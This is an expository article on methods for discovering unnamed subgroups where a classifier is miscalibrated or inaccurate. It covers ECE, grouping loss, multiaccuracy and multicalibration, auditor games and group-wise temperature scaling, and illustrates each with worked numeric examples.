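# Learning to find the subgroups on which a model is miscalibrated or inaccurate, without naming them in advance

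## Why can a model be reliable on average and wrong about a group nobody named?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an X-ray or a question, and returns an answer, usually with a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. Developers mostly judge classifiers by averages over a test set, namely the share of answers that were right and how well the numbers matched the results. These averages can look good even when the model does badly on one group of inputs. A group here is any set of inputs on which the model is judged separately, which papers also call a subgroup, slice or subpopulation. Developers can easily check a group they thought of beforehand, such as patients over 80 or questions about law, but they first have to find the groups nobody thought of, and a family of methods is designed to learn such groups from the data.

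### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer being right or, where the model forecasts a yes-or-no event, to the event. Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed frequency, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it formally: among all predictions with confidence p, the chance of a right answer must equal p, for every p from 0 to 1. Nobody can check this exactly on finite data, since confidence varies continuously. The usual substitute is to sort predictions into bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues use 15) and to compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The average gap, with each bin weighted by its number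 of predictions, is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the n predictions.

ECE drops the sign of the gap between accuracy and confidence, but the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence, keeps it. A single residual is not very informative, because an answer given with confidence 0.7 can only have a residual of +0.3 or −0.7. The average residual over a group is the group's signed calibration error. It is positive when the model is underconfident on that group and negative when it is overconfident. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the same sign convention.

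This literature also often uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared residual, and log loss, which is the mean of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Both are proper scores, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Calibration alone is a much weaker requirement. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) points out that a predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs if it returns the overall base rate for every one.

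The standard way to fix a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling. A network's last layer produces one raw score (a logit) per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a single number T, which the developer fits by minimizing log loss on validation data. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced a 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

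### A thousand answers at 0.7

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It gets 400 of 500 right in group A and 300 of 500 right in group B. All the answers fall into one bin and 700 of the 1,000 are right, so the ECE is zero and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Yet the mean residual is +0.1 on A and −0.1 on B. These errors cancel because ECE averages within the bin before it takes the absolute value.

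A proper score includes the error from this fault, but only as part of a total. The model's Brier score here is 0.21 and its log loss is 0.611. Had it given 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, the scores would have been 0.20 and 0.587. The 0.21 alone doesn't show whether any of the error was avoidable.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give nearly the same example, in which answers with confidence 0.7 split into regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8. They divide a proper score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when inputs share a confidence but differ in their true probability. In the example with A and B, the three terms are 0, 0.01 and 0.20. (Their Brier score sums over both classes, so their figures would be twice these.) The 0.01 is a lower bound, since A and B may themselves contain subgroups with different true probabilities.

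Recalibration based on confidence alone cannot fix this, because it changes every 0.7 to the same new value and leaves A and B 0.2 apart in accuracy. Temperature scaling is a correction of this type when each question has two possible answers. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same pattern in ConvNeXt, an image classifier, on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. After recalibration, the model's confidence matched its accuracy on average, but it remained strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. They found little or no such effect on the ordinary ImageNet photographs, so unfamiliar inputs seem to have been the main cause.

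A correction that improves calibration on average can also make it worse for a group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On the Pubmed graph, an existing recalibration method, GATS, cut overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.97% to 1.22%, but raised it from 1.60% to 4.44% on the quarter of nodes with the most links. GATS raised the model's confidence because the model was underconfident over the graph as a whole. On the well-connected nodes, however, the model was already overconfident in the upper part of the confidence range, so its confidence there needed to be lowered.

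A model is inaccurate on a group if it is often wrong there, and miscalibrated if its confidence does not match how often it is right. The example model is both on group B. If its confidence there were 0.6, it would be calibrated but still wrong 40% of the time. On group A it is more accurate than average but just as miscalibrated as on B. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked language models to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess was within a given margin. Even the best possible guesses would have been within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with a mean confidence of 53.4%. Claude Haiku 3, a model from 2024, was about as accurate, at 53.0%, but badly miscalibrated, with a mean confidence of 79.8%.

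A model can be about equally confident on two groups but less accurate on one of them. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a tree-based classifier was overconfident for every combination of race and education, by 0.017 to 0.116. Its mean confidence was 0.561 for Asian and other respondents with some college and 0.560 for Black respondents with some college, but its accuracy was 0.544 for the first group and 0.482 for the second.

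### What a list of groups leaves out

Those survey groups came from a list, and checking a list can reveal problems only in the groups on it. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the language model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. The overall reliability curve lay close to the diagonal, and calibration looked only slightly different when the people were split by how well known they were. Splitting them by nationality showed very poor calibration for almost all Indian and Chinese people. An auditor (a person or procedure that searches for a group on which the model does badly) that checked popularity but not nationality would have missed most of this miscalibration.

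Sometimes the attribute that matters isn't recorded anywhere. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. After the radiologist labelled the drains by hand, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model did worst on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. This is a failure of accuracy, since AUC measures ranking and doesn't directly measure calibration.

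The same paper also considers asking experts to list every relevant subclass in advance, but objects that such a list is limited by what its author understands and that new treatments can make it obsolete. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the problem is worst for images, audio and other inputs without named columns, where nobody can select a group with a simple query. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) still describes slicing data by recorded attributes as the standard approach, and objects that it misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical logs don't record.

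One might respond by recording more attributes and checking every combination of them, since checking each attribute separately is not enough. Suppose the 1,000 questions consist of 250 short science, 250 long science, 250 short history and 250 long history questions, and A consists of the short science and long history questions. Then the model gets 350 of 500 questions right in each of the four listed groups (short, long, science and history), so all four look perfectly calibrated. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the fairness version of this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, where a classifier can look fair on each listed group but be badly unfair on combinations of them.

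Groups defined by several attributes at once can contain too few people to measure a model's accuracy well. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) started with 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Three attributes made 32 groups, and 8 of those had fewer than 10 patients. An accuracy near 0.7, measured on n answers, has a standard error of about √(0.21/n). With 500 answers the standard error is 0.02, so a residual of 0.1 stands out clearly, but with 6 answers it is 0.19, and the same residual can't be distinguished from noise. A residual of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only at about 84 answers. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of answers in the example.

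Each available remedy has a drawback. The evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes are crossed, which leaves small groups unexamined. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that pools information across related groups, which considerably improves the estimates for small groups, but someone must still name the attributes. In *Beyond Metadata* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues predict missing attributes, such as age bracket or image quality, from the image itself. They then assess risk one attribute at a time because crossing all the attributes is too unstable, so this kind of audit would miss the failure in the short-and-long example above.

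At the other extreme, *Beyond probability partitions* proposes that an accurate model should be calibrated across any partition of the inputs. This cannot include every partition drawn after seeing the outcomes, because any model that is ever unsure would fail if its answers were sorted into right and wrong. Multicalibration, for instance, requires calibration only on the groups in a specified class.

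### Hard and soft groups

A group finder replaces the list. It is a learned function that takes an input, or the model's internal representation of it, and returns the input's membership in K groups. Under hard assignment, membership is all or nothing. Under soft assignment, each example gets K weights that sum to one, so an answer might belong 0.8 to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2. Wang and colleagues produce these weights with a softmax. Soft weights are useful largely because they change smoothly with the finder's parameters, while moving an example across a hard boundary makes the group's statistics jump. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, needs that smoothness.

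Write g_ik for the weight of example i in group k, y_i for its outcome and p_i for its confidence. Then:

- size: N_k = Σ_i g_ik
- accuracy: acc_k = Σ_i g_ik y_i / N_k
- mean confidence: conf_k = Σ_i g_ik p_i / N_k
- mean residual: r_k = Σ_i g_ik (y_i − p_i) / N_k = acc_k − conf_k

Hard groups are the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. All the sums must run over the same labelled examples. Wang and colleagues' printed formulas sum over only the labelled nodes but divide by the total weight of all nodes. Applied as written, they shrink both a group's accuracy and its confidence.

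Suppose a finder has partly learned the split in the running example. It gives each answer in A a weight of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, and each answer in B the reverse. Group 1 then has a size of 500 and contains 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 300 = 380 right answers.

| Group | Size | Right answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hard) | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
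| B (hard) | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 1 (soft) | 500 | 380 | 0.76 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| 2 (soft) | 500 | 320 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |

Blurring the group's boundary has shrunk the residual from 0.10 to 0.06, and setting every weight to 0.5 would reduce it to zero. A small residual on a soft group can therefore mean either that the model's error on the group is small, or that the error is large but the finder doesn't separate the group clearly from everyone else.

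### Reporting a weakness and correcting a confidence

People want discovered groups for two purposes, which require different things of the groups. The first is auditing, which means telling a developer, regulator or user where the model fails. A group used for this should be recognisable. A hospital can act on "pneumothorax without a chest drain", for example, by collecting more such images or by not relying on the model for them. Eyuboglu and colleagues require the model to perform poorly on a discovered group and the group to be coherent, and their method describes the group in words.

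The second purpose is correction, which means changing the model's confidence on new inputs from the group. Nobody needs to understand the group for this, but the method must be able to tell whether an input belongs to it before anyone knows the true label. Many groups found in audits don't meet this requirement. For example, the slicing functions in *Domino* take the true label as well as the input, but before diagnosis nobody knows which patients have an untreated pneumothorax.

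In the example, correction adds each group's mean residual to the confidence, which gives 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B. This doesn't make any more answers right, but it makes the confidence more useful. A rule that sends every answer with confidence below 0.65 to a human would have sent none before the correction, and sends all of B after it. Correcting with the half-learned soft groups has a much smaller effect. Adding their residuals in proportion to membership moves the confidence of an answer in A from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.736, about a third of the way to 0.8.

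For either purpose, the residuals should come from held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used to find the groups or fit a correction. It also helps to separate the two tasks, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do. They first learn a map of where the residuals are positive and negative, then use validation data to choose how strongly it should adjust the model's confidence.

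## Which groups should count when none is listed in advance?

An auditor cannot count every set of inputs as a group, because any model that is ever unsure would fail on groups chosen after seeing the outcomes. But if the only group were the set of all inputs, an audit would measure only average performance. So even methods that need no list of groups search a class of possible groups, whether or not their designers specify it. The class depends on the features the group finder receives and the functions it can compute from them.

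In the example of 1,000 answers at confidence 0.7, group A (80% right) consists of short science and long history questions, and group B (60% right) consists of the rest. Let u be +1 for short questions and −1 for long ones, and let v be +1 for science and −1 for history. The mean residual is 0.1·u·v. An auditor that can only compute weighted sums of u and v finds nothing, because the best weights are both zero, but one that can also use the product u·v finds A. If nobody recorded the subject, no auditor can find A from length alone, since short and long questions both have an accuracy of 0.7.

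### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) hold a model responsible only for computationally identifiable groups, meaning those whose membership a limited computation, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, can determine from a person's data. Without this limit, an auditor could wait for the outcomes and then present a set of people who did better than predicted, whether the model had neglected them or they had been lucky. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight. The two dry days have a mean residual of −0.8, but nothing known beforehand distinguished them from the others. The protection also depends on what the data record. If a lender records only membership in a poor community, no computation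 can pick out the members who would repay.

Given a class of groups, there are two common requirements. The weaker one is multiaccuracy. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, take a class C of functions c that assign each input a number between −1 and 1. A model p is multiaccurate with tolerance α if, for every c in C:

E[c(x) · (y − p(x))] ≤ α

(They write the residual with the opposite sign, which makes no difference if C contains −c whenever it contains c.) When c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the left side is the group's share of the inputs times its mean residual. For A, this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This definition allows small groups to have large residuals, since a group with 2% of the inputs and a residual of 0.5 contributes only 0.01. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead bound each group's mean residual and leave out groups below a minimum share γ of the population.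 Kim and colleagues' definition also covers soft groups, because c can be a membership weight. The half-learned group 1 from the example, with size 500 and residual 0.06, gives 0.03.

Multiaccuracy lets errors at different confidences cancel. If everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2, a model that gives half of them 0 and the other half 1 has a mean residual of zero. Multicalibration closes this gap. For every group S in the class and every confidence v, it requires:

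| E[y | x in S, p(x) = v] − v | ≤ α

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow exceptions to calibration on at most a fraction α of each group. Their algorithm rounds confidences into bins and skips bins that are nearly empty.

A simple loop achieves either property. It finds a group (for multicalibration, a group at one confidence level) whose mean residual exceeds α, adds that residual to the confidence of the group's members, and repeats. Each step lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by the share of inputs corrected times the squared residual. In the example, correcting A lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and correcting B does the same, so the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.20. The loop must stop because the distance can't fall below zero. For multiaccuracy, the starting distance is at most 1/4 when every confidence starts at 1/2. There can then be at most 1/(4γα²)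 corrections if the group averages are known exactly. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the limit is 1,000.

The same argument explains why multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is less than 6α higher.

### Searching for a group means predicting the residual

The loop needs a way to find the groups. Checking them one by one takes time proportional to their number, and 30 yes-or-no attributes define over a billion groups if any subset of the attributes can define one. The alternative is to treat the search as a prediction problem.

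Write r for the residual y − p(x). The auditor wants a function h, with values between −1 and 1, for which E[h(x)·r] is large. Suppose it tries instead to predict r from x by least squares. The squared error expands to:

E[(r − h(x))²] = E[r²] − 2·E[h(x)·r] + E[h(x)²]

The term E[r²] is the error of always predicting zero. Any h with lower error must have E[h(x)·r] greater than half of E[h(x)²], and so greater than zero, which means it identifies inputs where the model errs in a consistent direction. Conversely, if some h has E[h(x)·r] = a > 0, then multiplying h by a/E[h(x)²] gives a predictor whose error is lower than E[r²] by a²/E[h(x)²], which is at least a². So if an auditor can rescale its functions, finding a miscalibrated group and predicting the residual from the input are the same task.

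In the example, E[r²] is 0.21. The function that is 1 on A and 0 on B has a = 0.05, and after rescaling it lowers the error by 0.05²/0.5 = 0.005. The function that is +1 on A and −1 on B lowers it by 0.01. Blurred membership gives the same gain here, because the difference between the two soft weights is +0.6 on A and −0.6 on B, so a = 0.06 and the gain is 0.06²/0.36 = 0.01. The regression rescales the blurred weights to match the full residuals of ±0.1, whereas adding the soft groups' residuals in proportion to membership moved the confidence by only about a third of that amount. Even a gain of 0.01 is under 5% of the total squared residual, so a flexible auditor with little data can easily fit noise.

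Kim and colleagues built an auditor of this kind for a network that classifies faces as male or female. The auditor was a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, trained to predict a quantity that grows with the residual. It received a compressed encoding of each photograph but no information about race or skin colour. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, shifts the model's predictions by the fitted function and then audits again. After five rounds with 855 labelled faces, the error on dark-skinned women in a separate test set fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. The auditor in effect found an unlabelled group and then narrowed it, since the three test images with the highest scores showed both black and white women in the first round and only dark-skinned women in the second.

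On a second, larger set of faces, the error on women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the error on men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" property, but it allows a group's error to triple, plus a margin, so it offers little reassurance for a group whose error starts near zero.

They also varied the auditor's features. An encoding trained separately from the classifier left an error of 12.5% on dark-skinned women, against 13.6% and 17.0% for features taken from the classifier's own last two layers. These are 11, 12 and 15 mistakes among about 88 women, so the ranking is uncertain. The overall errors on the larger set, 4.1%, 4.9% and 4.5%, support the separate encoding more strongly. They plausibly suggest that a classifier's own features may have discarded information about the groups it classifies poorly.

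### The hardness of auditing, and a game between learner and auditor

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, when group membership is yes-or-no, learning a multicalibrated predictor for a class of functions and weak agnostic learning for that class are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. In weak agnostic learning, if some function in the class predicts the labels better than a coin toss by a given margin, the learner must find a function that beats the coin toss by some smaller margin. No function in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

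Kearns and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for two fairness criteria other than calibration, equal acceptance rates and equal false positive rates. Suppose that black men, black women, white men and white women are equally common, and that a classifier accepts only black men and white women. A rule that predicts "accepted" for black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Since the overall acceptance rate is 50%, making the same prediction for everyone would be right only half the time. A group that the classifier treats differently can thus be used to predict its decisions, and a good enough prediction rule can be used to find such a group.

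Because of this equivalence, hardness results from learning theory also apply to auditing. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit even simple classes, such as all combinations of yes-or-no attributes or all linear thresholds. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, since the data needed to estimate the rates of all 2^d groups grows only in proportion to d, the number of attributes. An auditor that reports nothing may therefore have missed a group, whereas anyone can check a reported group by computing one average on held-out data. These are worst-case results, and auditing may still be feasible on a particular dataset. Kearns and colleagues point out that their equivalence holds for each distribution separately, so a learning method that works well on a dataset can also audit well on it.

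They also use the auditor during training. They look for the classifier with the lowest error that satisfies, for every group g in the class:

Pr(x in g and y = 0) · |FP − FP(g)| ≤ γ

Here FP is the overall false positive rate, FP(g) is the rate within the group, and γ is the permitted violation. They recast the problem as a zero-sum game. A Learner chooses a classifier, and an Auditor chooses a group and says whether its false positive rate is too high or too low. The payoff is the classifier's error plus a penalty for the amount by which the chosen group's violation exceeds γ. The Learner tries to lower the payoff and the Auditor to raise it. When the Auditor names a group with too many false positives, each false positive inside the group adds more to the payoff and each one outside adds less. For both players, finding the best reply is then an ordinary classification problem with a separate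 penalty for each example. In the version they tested, each player replies in every round to the average of the opponent's past moves. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

The test used records of 1,994 US communities. The Learner predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, and the Auditor could choose any group defined by a linear threshold on 18 features, most of them racial statistics. Always predicting low crime would give an error of 0.30. The game's classifiers ranged from one with an error of about 0.21 and no violation to one with an error of 0.12 and a violation of 0.025. A violation of that size could mean that the false positive rate for low-crime communities making up a tenth of the data differs from the overall rate by 25 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same records, and their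 Auditor used linear regression as a heuristic, so "no violation" means only that this regression found none on the training data. Neural adversaries keep the two-player structure but can search richer classes of groups.

### When every input is its own group

The finest class of groups treats each input as its own group. Calibration on these groups is called individual calibration, and it requires the confidence to be exactly right for every input. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) shows that no test on finite data can verify this for a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input. The paper studies regression, where the forecast is a distribution over a number such as a crime rate, but the idea is easier to see with yes-or-no outcomes.

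Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, so a confidence of 0.7 is correct for every question. Now suppose instead that someone fixed in advance whether the model would get each possible question right or wrong, by tossing a coin with a 70% chance of "right". A confidence of 0.7 is then off by 0.3 on the questions it will get right and by 0.7 on the others. As long as no question comes up twice, data from the two cases look the same.

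The proof starts with any test that passes the forecaster with probability κ in the first world. Averaged over all possible coin results, the test also passes the forecaster with probability κ in the second. So for at least one set of results, it passes the forecaster with probability at least κ, even though the forecaster is wrong about every input. In the regression setting, the forecaster's error in that world is at least 1/4 for every input, on a measure whose maximum is 1/2. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test.

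One option is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. A method in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) relies on this assumption to estimate the distribution at each point from its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of features grows.

Zhao and colleagues also define a weaker property, adversarial group calibration, which requires a calibration error of at most ε on every set that holds at least a share δ of the inputs. Setting a minimum group size does not make the property verifiable. In the world of pre-tossed coins, the questions marked "right" make up about 70% of all questions and have a mean residual of +0.3. They prove the regression version by splitting the inputs by whether the outcome lies above or below the predicted median. One side must contain at least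 half of the inputs, and the error there is at least 1/8. A minimum size ensures that each group has enough answers to average, but only restricting the class of groups excludes those drawn with hindsight.

Researchers therefore measure a proxy, which Chung and colleagues describe as average calibration within large enough subsets of the dataset. Zhao and colleagues looked at the worst group holding 20% of the test data. They also checked groups that are easy to describe, formed by splitting each feature at its median and intersecting any two of the splits. On the crime dataset that Kearns and colleagues also used, recalibration after training improved average calibration but had little effect on the worst groups.

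They propose randomising the forecast. The same input then gets a forecast that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so no group's forecasts are always wrong in the same direction. However, randomising makes forecasts vaguer. In the extreme, a forecaster that ignores the input and returns very wide random distributions is almost perfectly calibrated for every individual but useless. In a simulated loan market, the bank did worse with randomised forecasts when customers applied at random, but better when customers exploited its mistakes.

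### Grouping loss

Between a single average and one group per input, it helps to know how much variation the model's confidence conceals. Grouping loss, one of the three parts of a proper score, measures this. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, define it under squared error as the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same confidence:

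GL(p) = Var[p*(x) | confidence = p]

where p*(x) is the true probability for input x. In the running example this variance is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01, if A and B contain no further variation.

Nobody observes p*, so an auditor has to approximate it with averages. The estimator from *Beyond calibration* divides the inputs at each confidence level into regions of feature space and compares the share of right answers between regions. The choice of regions matters as much as the auditor's choice of functions did. Dividing the 1,000 answers by length gives two regions, each with a 0.7 share of right answers, and so an estimate of zero, while dividing them by both length and subject gives the full 0.01. The estimator misses variation inside a region, which biases the estimate downward. Chance differences between regions bias it upward, by about 0.21/50 = 0.004 with 50 answers per region,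 unless the estimator corrects for them.

Whether a grouping loss matters depends on the decision. Suppose the penalty is 0.65 for using a wrong answer and 0.35 for sending a right answer to a human. Using an answer then has the lower expected penalty when its chance of being right is above 0.65, so a rule based on the model's confidence uses every answer at confidence 0.7. Answers in B are right with probability 0.6, so using one has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, while sending it to a human would have an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. The rule therefore adds an avoidable penalty of 0.05 per answer in B, or 0.025 per answer overall. If the two penalties were equal, the threshold would be 0.5, A and B would both lie above it, and the grouping loss of 0.01 would add no avoidable penalty.

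No recalibration based on confidence alone can recover the 0.025. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the best rule that uses only the confidence recalibrates it and applies the threshold set by the costs. Any remaining loss comes from grouping. They also derive a lower bound on that loss. When the recalibrated confidence c is at or above the threshold t, and the costs add up to 1 as they do here, the bound is GL − (1 − c)(c − t), or zero if this is negative. At a threshold of 0.65 it gives 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.05, which is negative, so the bound is zero although the true loss is 0.025. At a threshold of 0.7 it gives 0.01, and the true loss is 0.05. The bound must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, so a low value doesn't show that the groups are harmless. In their experiments on language tasks, estimates of these losses nevertheless identified the cases where fine-tuning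 was worth doing instead of recalibration alone.

### Groups that nobody can observe directly

All the groups so far are functions of the input, even when membership is a matter of degree. In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) instead treat the population as a mixture of k hidden subpopulations. Each person comes from one subpopulation, which influences their features, and the outcome depends only on those features. The features determine the probability that a person came from each subpopulation, but usually don't identify which one with certainty. Dai and colleagues call such groups statistically identifiable because the difficulty is inferring membership accurately rather than computing it quickly.

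They define two calibration errors for this setting. Let g_ik be the probability that person i belongs to subpopulation k, and let v range over bins of confidence. Discriminant calibration error assigns each person wholly to the most likely subpopulation:

max over k and v of | Σ_i 1[k is most likely for i] · 1[p_i in v] · (y_i − p_i) |

Likelihood calibration error divides each person among all the subpopulations in proportion to probability:

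max over k and v of | Σ_i g_ik · 1[p_i in v] · (y_i − p_i) |

These errors are sums over people, not averages. If the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the running example are the true membership probabilities, the discriminant error is computed with all of A assigned to group 1 and is 500 × 0.1 = 50. The likelihood error is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, which equals the group's size (500) times its soft residual (0.06).

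The smaller number is correct in this model. A fifth of Group 1's members come from B, so the group's true mean residual is 0.06, and the discriminant error exaggerates it. With the half-learned finder, the same 0.06 understated the problem, so we can't interpret a soft residual without knowing what the weights represent.

Hard assignment can also leave a small group with no members. If nobody has more than a 40% chance of belonging to the group and everyone is more likely to belong to some larger one, its discriminant error is zero however badly the model performs on it. The likelihood error still includes the group. Dai and colleagues give this as one reason for the soft version, along with its robustness to changes in the groups' relative sizes.

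Dai and colleagues control either error by considering every plausible clustering of people and calibrating for all of them at once, using an algorithm for multicalibration. The more obvious approach is to cluster people first and then calibrate within each cluster. For predictions made one at a time, they prove that their method's total error over T predictions grows in proportion to √T, even if the clusters overlap heavily. For clustering first, they obtain a rate of T^(2/3), and only when the clusters are well separated. Ignoring constants, the average error after a million predictions is 0.001 for their method and 0.01 for clustering first. A model can therefore be calibrated on hidden groups without anyone identifying them first. The designer must still choose a family of distributions for the subpopulations, such as Gaussians, and that choice determines which clusterings count as plausible.

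## How can a model learn groups together with a correction for each?

An auditor finds a group and then corrects the model's confidence there. A group finder can instead train together with the corrections to lower the same loss. A division of the inputs is then good if correcting each part separately makes the confidence more accurate, so good groups need no separate definition. Earlier methods took their groups from a list, a heuristic or a separately grown decision tree. In *Beyond probability partitions* (2023), Yang, Zhan and Gan proposed learning the groups instead.

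### Partitioned calibration error

Yang and colleagues start with a measure of calibration error that covers any way of dividing up the inputs. A partition P puts each input in exactly one group G. The partitioned calibration error is:

PCE = Σ_P p(P) · Σ_{G in P} p(G) · L(acc_G, conf_G)

Here p(P) is the weight given to partition P, p(G) is the share of inputs in group G, and L measures the gap between the group's accuracy and its mean confidence. If there is only one partition, into confidence bins, and L is the absolute difference, the formula gives the ordinary ECE.

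If all inputs form one group, PCE is zero for a model that always returns the base rate. If every input is its own group, PCE compares each forecast with a single outcome. In that case, with unlimited data and a proper score as L, the forecast that minimises PCE is the true probability for each input. The absolute difference would not work as L because overconfidence can lower it. For the 1,000 answers at confidence 0.7, of which 700 are right, it averages 0.42, but it would fall to 0.30 if the model gave every answer a confidence of 1.

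Dividing the same answers into A (80% right) and B (60% right) gives a PCE of 0.1, using the absolute difference. A single group for all inputs is not much use for correction because it ignores the differences between them, and neither is a separate group for each input, because each group then has only one outcome. Yang and colleagues learn a partition between these extremes during training.

### One loss for the groups and the temperatures

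Their group finder is a linear layer followed by a softmax. It reads the classifier's internal features, which stay fixed, and gives each input i a soft weight g_ik in each of K groups. Each group k has its own temperature T_k. Write q_k(y|x) for the probability of label y after dividing the logits by T_k. Training minimises:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ_i ln( Σ_k g_ik · q_k(y_i|x_i) )

plus λ times the sum of the squared weights in the linear layer. The paper prints the first part without the minus sign, and minimising that version would make the true labels less likely.

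Suppose each of the 1,000 questions has two possible answers. A single temperature can't improve on T = 1, because the model's confidence of 0.7 already matches the 70% of answers that are right, so the log loss stays at 0.611. If the finder separates A from B, a temperature of 0.61 raises the confidence on A to 0.8, and a temperature of 2.09 lowers the confidence on B to 0.6. The log loss falls to 0.587.

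Training approaches such a solution in small steps. With these two temperatures, a right answer has a lower loss in group 1, where it gets a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6. A wrong answer has a lower loss in group 2, where the true outcome gets 0.4 instead of 0.2. The finder has no access to which answers are right, so it can only use features that tend to accompany right answers. If each input must belong entirely to one group, inputs of a given kind belong in group 1 when the model's accuracy on them is above about 0.71. Moving them there changes the best temperature for each group, which changes the best groups again. Two groups that started with the same temperature and the same memberships would stay identical, but Yang and colleagues start both the temperatures and the memberships from random values.

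Joint training can also make up for blurred groups. With the half-learned finder from earlier, whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2, correcting each group alone moved the confidence on A only from 0.7 to 0.736. The joint loss instead scores the weighted average of the two groups' corrected confidences. It is lowest when these are 0.867 for group 1 and 0.533 for group 2, which average to 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, as they should. However, 0.867 is not the accuracy of any group, so an auditor could not report it as one.

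### Separate data and many partitions

A flexible finder can also lower the loss by fitting noise. Yang and colleagues therefore fit the finder, along with temporary temperatures, on the validation data used to decide when to stop training the classifier. They then assign each input to a single group and fit a new temperature for each group on held-out data. In their supplement, training everything in a single stage gave a higher ECE than ungrouped temperature scaling on all nine models they tested. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE was 3.58% with single-stage training, 1.82% with ungrouped temperature scaling and 1.74% with the two-stage method.

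They repeat the procedure from 20 random starts and average the 20 corrected probabilities. Like temperature scaling, this doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, because the corrected probabilities all have the same top class, and so does their average.

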